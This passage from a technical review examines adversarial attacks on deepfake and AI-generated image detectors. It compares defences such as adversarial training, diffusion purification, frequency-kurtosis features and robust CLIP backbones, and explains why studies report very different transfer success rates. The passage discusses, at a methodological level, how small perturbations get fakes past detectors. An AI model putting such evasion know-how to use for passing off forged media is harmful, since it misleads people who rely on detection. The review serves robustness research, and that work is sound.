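Adversarial training failed completely for DIRE, and for LaRE² it worked well only on FLUX images. It also left most of the detectors with mediocre accuracy on clean images.

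Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by how far an attack changes the features that the classifier receives. They measure this as

ρ = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the reconstruction error of image x. For DIRE, ρ averages about 0.9, so the attack changes the reconstruction error by almost as much as the error itself. Little of the original evidence is then left for a classifier to learn from. LaRE² has lower values, and its accuracy under attack tends to be higher where ρ is smaller.

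The training procedure may partly explain the poor results. Computing gradients through the full diffusion process for every batch would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues used shortcuts. For DIRE, they perturbed the reconstruction error directly instead of the image. For LaRE², they perturbed the image but ignored the gradient through the step that computes the error. Neither detector was trained against the full attack it later faced, so a version of the training that used more computation might work better.

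These are white-box tests, which are harder for a detector to withstand than transferred attacks. A detector that fails them might still resist examples from most surrogates, but a fixed test can't establish this because an attacker can retrain the surrogate in the same way as the target.

#### Removing the perturbation before classification

A defender can also try to clean the detector's input instead of retraining the detector. Diffusion purification adds some noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to try to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Jiang and colleagues tried this at five strengths, and in most settings accuracy under attack stayed near 50%. Their attack wasn't designed to survive purification, and one that was could presumably do at least as well.

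Purification also damaged the evidence the detectors need. On clean images, it reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 53.8% for AEROBLADE and 51.1% for LaRE². Many face forgery detectors also rely on faint traces, which a purifier strong enough to remove a perturbation might well remove too.

Feature squeezing, a related defence, uses a simplified copy of the image, such as one with fewer colour levels, only as a check. The system classifies both the original and the copy, and flags the image as adversarial if the results disagree. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such checks extensively on general image classifiers, but not systematically on recent deepfake detectors built on large pretrained backbones.

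### Changing the evidence a detector uses

Shahjahan and colleagues wanted a defence that needs no adversarial examples, since these are scarce and attackers can adapt to them. Their method adds features that Abdullah and colleagues' attack has little reason to alter. It splits an image into blocks, converts each block to frequencies, and calculates four statistics of the frequency strengths: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis. For a frequency strength c with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

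kurtosis = average of (c − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare, extreme values because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. Generators such as StyleGAN2 enlarge small images in stages, which leaves isolated spikes in the frequency spectrum. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that surrogate-guided edits can make the mean and variance look natural without removing these spikes.

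Five of Abdullah and colleagues' eight detectors were rebuilt with the new statistics and tested on the existing adversarial faces. With CLIP-ResNet as the surrogate, the DCT detector's loss of recall fell from 88.35% to 9.80%, and CNN-F's fell from 70.85% to 15.03%. Patch-Forensics improved much less, with its loss falling from 72.76% to 58.60%.

Shahjahan and colleagues measured the 72.76%, but Abdullah and colleagues reported 40.96% for the same detector and surrogate. The two teams also got different results for DE-FAKE. Attacks using the EfficientNet surrogate cut its recall by 75.76% in the original study and by 26.90% in the repeat. Shahjahan and colleagues contacted the original team but had not resolved the discrepancy, which also casts some doubt on the "before" figure for Patch-Forensics in the retraining test.

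These improvements were all measured on fixed images. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues also adapted the attack to match the kurtosis of real images across the frequency spectrum. The improved DCT detector then lost about 30% of its recall, roughly three times as much as before.

Attacks that add noise reduced detection far more. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Shahjahan and colleagues' detector on general video and attacked it with full access. On one general benchmark, the detector caught every generated clip before the attack and none after changes of at most 2/255. On clips of invented politicians, it caught 23% before the attack, 2% after changes of at most 1/255 and none when the limit was 2/255. Shahjahan and colleagues had mostly excluded noise attacks from their tests because the noise in an existing dataset visibly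 degraded the images, but that objection hardly applies to changes this small.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Cakiroglu and colleagues also built Tau-Anchor, a detector that held up much better. Its backbone is a version of CLIP already adversarially pretrained at large scale. They retrained the last part of the backbone and a linear classifier on real and generated video clips. At each training step they computed new perturbations on the current network, pushing generated clips towards "real" and real clips towards "generated".

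They describe robustness with two quantities. The margin is how far a clip's score lies on the correct side of the threshold, and the reach is how far an attack within the budget can move the score towards the threshold. A generated clip keeps its label under every permitted attack exactly when

margin ≥ reach.

For the detectors built on the robust backbone, the measured reach grew almost in proportion to the perturbation budget, as the first-order formula for damage would predict. It increased by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4 as the budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255. The median generated clip kept its label up to a perturbation of 5.3/255 to 8.4/255, depending on the detector. For STREAM, a published detector without a robust backbone, the median was 0.08/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary video file can store.

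The next table shows the share of generated clips each detector still caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of real clips. The attacker had full access in every case.

| Detector | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP backbone, linear classifier | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust backbone, linear classifier | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
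| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% |

With only a linear classifier on top, the robust backbone resisted the attacks fairly well but missed most generated clips even without an attack. Tau-Anchor's adversarial retraining made the backbone useful for detection while preserving much of its resistance.

Tau-Anchor's extra loss term, which pushes generated clips further from the threshold, contributed less. On a smaller set of attacked clips, standard adversarial training of the same backbone kept 69.1% of generated clips flagged at 2/255, compared with 69.2% for Tau-Anchor. At 4/255, standard adversarial training kept 55.1% flagged and Tau-Anchor kept 59.3%.

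Robustness also carried over to a new dataset in this experiment, which it mostly failed to do for Serrano and colleagues. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained on a general video benchmark and tested on political clips. Four of the eight generators used for those clips were new to the detector. Under attack at a budget of 2/255, Tau-Anchor still correctly labeled 86% of the generated clips it had caught before the attack. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, so it isn't clear whether the robust backbone, the fresh training perturbations or the data explains the different results.

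Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make real footage look generated. Tau-Anchor flagged 8% of the real clips as generated before the attack, 14% at 2/255 and 22% at 4/255. Four published detectors flagged nearly all of them at 1/255. Most retraining studies don't report this kind of error.

The attacker in these tests already has the detector's weights, so the results don't rely on keeping them secret. The error rate does depend on how large a perturbation the attacker can use. The largest in the political test was 4/255, half the 8/255 used in many transfer studies, and at that size Tau-Anchor lost about a quarter of its detections. Tau-Anchor also classifies whole frames of video made from text prompts. No comparable test exists for detectors that work on cropped faces and have to recognise swaps and reenactments.

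## Why the reported success rates disagree

In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues reported that PGD examples made on one detector fooled a different one 89.8% of the time. In September, Mamede and colleagues reported average success rates of 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. The difference in perturbation budgets, 9/255 and 8/255, explains very little of the gap, because by the first-order formula the larger budget does only 12.5% more damage.

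The two teams also had no attacks in common. PGD may well transfer better than CW-EOT and FGSM. CW-EOT stops changing the image once the surrogate's score is well below its threshold, whereas Serrano and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed four steps, enough to use the full perturbation budget. But FGSM also transferred 56.5% of the time in January, even though it failed on 28% of images when it had full access to the target. An attack that weak shouldn't transfer so well unless the detectors have a lot in common.

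They do, as a comparison of the pairs in the two studies shows:

| | January | September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with the same backbone | At least 12 of 20, probably all 20 | 15% |
| Pairs with the same training fakes | All | 19% |
| Pairs with the same pretraining | Probably all | 49% |
| Images that count towards the ASR | All attacked images | Fakes the target caught before the attack |

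### The backbones behind the January detectors

Serrano and colleagues chose their five detectors to represent different ways of finding forgeries. All five are in *DeepfakeBench*, where Yan and colleagues give Xception as the backbone of four: the plain Xception detector, UCF, SPSL and SRM. They describe the fifth, RECCE, only as "designed networks". However, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), who introduced RECCE in *End-to-End Reconstruction-Classification Learning for Face Forgery Detection*, also implemented it on Xception, so the DeepfakeBench version probably uses Xception too.

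A copy of SPSL's DeepfakeBench settings, posted online as *Upload spsl.yaml*, selects the full Xception instead of the shortened version, although Serrano and colleagues describe SPSL as a shallow network. The main change to Xception is a fourth input channel alongside the three colours, presumably for the phase spectrum.

The overlap in backbones among DeepfakeBench's detectors is partly deliberate. Yan and colleagues replaced the original ResNet-50 in the DSP-FWA detector with Xception so that differences in performance would reflect the detection method and not the backbone. This makes the benchmark suitable for fair comparisons of detection methods, but a poor source of detectors for measuring transfer between architectures.

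Five detectors form 20 ordered pairs, of which 12 involve only the four confirmed Xception detectors and eight involve RECCE. Serrano and colleagues publish only the average over all 20, but RECCE can't have been much of an outlier. Even if PGD had succeeded every time on the 12 Xception pairs, it would have had to average 74.5% on the RECCE pairs to reach the overall 89.8%.

A shared backbone isn't enough to explain the gap. In September, AutoAttack's transfer success rate between detectors with the same backbone averaged only 21% to 32%, depending on the backbone.

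### Training data and pretraining

All five January detectors were trained on fakes from the same four forgery methods in FaceForensics++. In September, only 11 of the 59 possible surrogates for each target were trained on the same fakes as the target.

It is less clear whether the January detectors were pretrained. Serrano and colleagues write that they trained the models "from scratch", which normally means starting from random weights. But they also say they followed the DeepfakeBench procedure, which uses ImageNet weights wherever possible. In the software's instructions, Yan, Zhang and colleagues tell users to download these weights before training, and the SPSL settings specify a file of pretrained Xception weights. Serrano and colleagues may only mean that they didn't continue training a finished detector, since they use "from scratch" in that sense when they describe adversarial training.

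The detectors' accuracy also suggests that they used pretrained weights. Yan and colleagues found that Xception did clearly worse without pretraining, by about 10% on one dataset. They also tested the five designs, which averaged an AUC of 0.963 on FaceForensics++ and 0.748 on Celeb-DF. The January versions reached 0.954 and 0.798, which would be surprisingly good for networks that started from random weights.

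In either case, probably none of the January pairs combined two different kinds of pretraining, whereas about half of the September pairs did. AutoAttack succeeded on those mismatched pairs only 2% to 3% of the time, which lowers the September averages a lot.

A typical January pair therefore shares its backbone, its training data and probably its pretraining. The September experiment contains no such pair, because two of its detectors that matched on all three would be the same detector. The published effects allow a rough guess at what such a pair would have scored. If the effects simply add up, CW-EOT would succeed about 3.5% of the time between detectors with none of the three in common, and a pair with all three would reach

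3.5 + 13.5 + 21.3 + 19.0 ≈ 57%.

This is about three times the September average, but well short of 89.8%. The effects may reinforce each other instead of merely adding up, and PGD may explain some of the remaining gap.

The September experiment established that sharing each of these factors is associated with more transfer. These factors probably explain most of the gap between the two studies, but this is untested. The most direct test would be to run the January version of PGD on the September detectors.

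### An intermediate case

Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, tested detectors with different backbones but the same training images and ImageNet pretraining. They used images of general scenes, not faces, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their main surrogate was CNNSpot, the ResNet detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues that Carlini and Farid had attacked. On ProGAN images, PGD examples made on CNNSpot fooled a DenseNet 77.6% of the time, a MobileNet 73.0%, a Swin transformer 70.2%, an EfficientNet 49.4% and a ViT 41.0%.

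High transfer rates don't require a shared backbone. But when Diao and colleagues used MobileNet as the surrogate, PGD succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time against CNNSpot and the other four networks. Changing the surrogate can move the average by tens of percentage points even when the training data, pretraining and attack settings stay the same. The five detectors in the January study are a small sample for estimating a general transfer rate.

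Diao and colleagues also invented FPBA, the third attack in the January study. It transferred better than PGD in the original tests (50.5% against 42.1% on average) but much worse in the January study (59.9% against 89.8%). Serrano and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and ran it for four steps instead of ten, which may have weakened it. FPBA is also meant to help attacks transfer between different types of network, which would be of little use when the detectors all share a backbone.

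### Which images count

The two studies also use different denominators for the ASR. If a target misses 20 of 100 fakes without any attack and the attack gets another 8 past it, the ASR is 10% over the fakes it had caught and 28% over all of them. In general, if the target misses a share e of fakes without an attack, and those misses still get through afterwards,

ASR over all fakes = e + (1 − e) × ASR over detected fakes.

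A completely useless attack has an ASR of zero by one count and e by the other.

Diao's, Mamede's and Musso's teams exclude images that the target had already misclassified, whereas Serrano's team counts every attacked image. Mamede's team cites the January study as a precedent for this exclusion, but that study's formula includes those images.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the share of fakes each detector caught before and after the attack, so readers can calculate either rate. Their NF detector caught 71.1% of fakes before PGD and 25.7% after it. The ASR is therefore 74.3% over all fakes, or 63.9% over the fakes detected before the attack, assuming the detector still missed the ones it had originally missed.

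#### The effect on a new dataset

Leaving out the errors that the detectors make without an attack lowers the January figure of 89.8% only to about 88%. Serrano and colleagues don't report those error rates, but we can estimate them from the AUCs. If the scores of real and fake images follow two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them, an AUC of 0.954 corresponds to an error rate of about 12%.

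On Celeb-DF, the AUC of 0.798 corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. Correcting for these errors lowers the ASR between different models from 66.7% to an estimated 54% for PGD, and from 49.2% to an estimated 30% for FGSM. The correction could be larger, because a threshold suited to FaceForensics++ may work poorly on Celeb-DF.

The success rates of around 50% on Celeb-DF don't seem enough to support Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that attackers don't need the defender's data. More than half of FGSM's 49.2% may be ordinary error, and the surrogates were trained on the same dataset as the targets.

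Including fakes that the detector already missed in the ASR can hide a drop in the attack's effectiveness. For example, a detector might miss 5% of familiar fakes and 30% of unfamiliar ones before any attack. If an attack then fools it on 40% of the familiar fakes it had caught but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, the ASR over all fakes is 43% on the familiar data and 44% on the unfamiliar data, even though the attack is half as effective on the unfamiliar fakes.

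When the ASR counts only detected fakes and the target detects very few from a new generator, the ASR is based on a handful of images, most of which the target may have only narrowly detected. An operator also needs the miss rate without an attack, because a low ASR is not very reassuring if the target already misses most fakes.

### Separate rates for real and fake images

An ASR that combines real and fake images can hide an almost complete failure on one of the two classes. Diao and colleagues report separate rates for real and fake images on several target detectors, all attacked with FPBA. The first two rows below are for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, with rates averaged over six generators. The other rows are for ProGAN images.

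| Surrogate → target | Real images | Fakes | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin → CNNSpot | 3.2% | 93.0% | 28.0% |
| Swin → ViT | 0.3% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| CNNSpot → LGrad | 14.6% | 85.8% | 50.2% |
| CNNSpot → FreqNet | 5.8% | 88.4% | 47.1% |
| CNNSpot → GramNet | 76.4% | 99.2% | 87.8% |
| CNNSpot → UnivFD | 31.5% | 1.7% | 16.6% |

After the attack, CNNSpot missed nearly all the fakes it had previously detected, while its classifications of real images hardly changed. The 28.0% figure alone could misleadingly suggest that CNNSpot is fairly robust.

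The combined rate is so low because real images dominate the count. On pictures from the generator Midjourney, CNNSpot correctly classified 99.4% of real images but only 24.7% of fakes, so real images made up about four fifths of those eligible for the attack. The attack then fooled it on 3.0% of the real images and on every one of the fakes. Weighting the two rates by the number of images in each class gives

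(99.4 × 3.0% + 24.7 × 100%) ÷ (99.4 + 24.7) ≈ 22%,

which is close to the published 22.9%. After the attack, CNNSpot caught no Midjourney fakes at all.

Diao and colleagues observe that transfer rates are higher on generators whose images the detectors classify accurately. Much of that pattern comes from this weighting. On images from ADM and BigGAN, the combined rates against CNNSpot are 5.0% and 6.2%, but the rate on fakes alone is 100% for both.

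Those two figures of 100% rest on very few images, because CNNSpot caught only about 1% of ADM fakes and 0.2% of BigGAN fakes before the attack. Diao and colleagues therefore advise testing attacks only on data that the detectors classify well. If we count only the three generators where both targets caught at least 92% of fakes, the average ASR on fakes falls from 93% to 86% for CNNSpot and from 66% to 34% for ViT. ViT then looks much less vulnerable, though the imbalance between the classes remains.

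UnivFD, which uses a frozen CLIP backbone, failed in the opposite direction. The attack made it label many real images fake but got hardly any fakes past it. Diao and colleagues suspect that the other detectors in the lower rows overfit to a narrow set of low-level traces, so a small disturbance can make a fake look real. They do not explain UnivFD's behaviour.

#### What a combined rate can still tell

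When a test uses equal numbers of real and fake images and the combined rate is p%, the rate on fakes can be anywhere from (2p − 100)% to 2p%, but not below 0% or above 100%. On such a test, FreqNet's combined rate of 47.1% would be compatible with any rate on fakes from 0% to 94.2%.

Serrano and colleagues describe their classes as balanced. If their test sets were half real and half fake, PGD's 89.8% means that it succeeded on at least 79.6% of each class. Detectors that labelled everything "real" couldn't have produced that figure. FGSM's 56.5% is far less informative, because the rate on fakes could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. For the Celeb-DF results, which are near 50%, the rate on fakes could be almost anything.

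Combining results for real and fake images probably doesn't explain why the January rates are higher than the September ones. Mamede and colleagues attacked only fakes, which were easier to attack than real images for five of the six targets in the table above. Adding real images would more likely have lowered their averages than raised them.

### What a transfer result must state

| What to state | What goes wrong without it |
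| --- | --- |
| Backbone, starting weights and training data of both detectors | "Different models" may share all three, as in January |
| Attack, budget, number of steps and stopping rule | FPBA beats PGD in one study and loses to it in another |
| How each detector crops and resizes the face | A rate for identical inputs may not apply to separately built systems |
| The target's error rate without an attack, at the threshold used | Ordinary errors on new data look like successful attacks |
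| Which images count towards the ASR | The same result can be 10% or 28% |
| Separate rates and image counts for real and fake images | A combined 28.0% can hide 93.0% on fakes |
| Results for each pair, and how many surrogates the attacker may try | CW-EOT's 19.52% for an average surrogate becomes 62.59% for the strict oracle |
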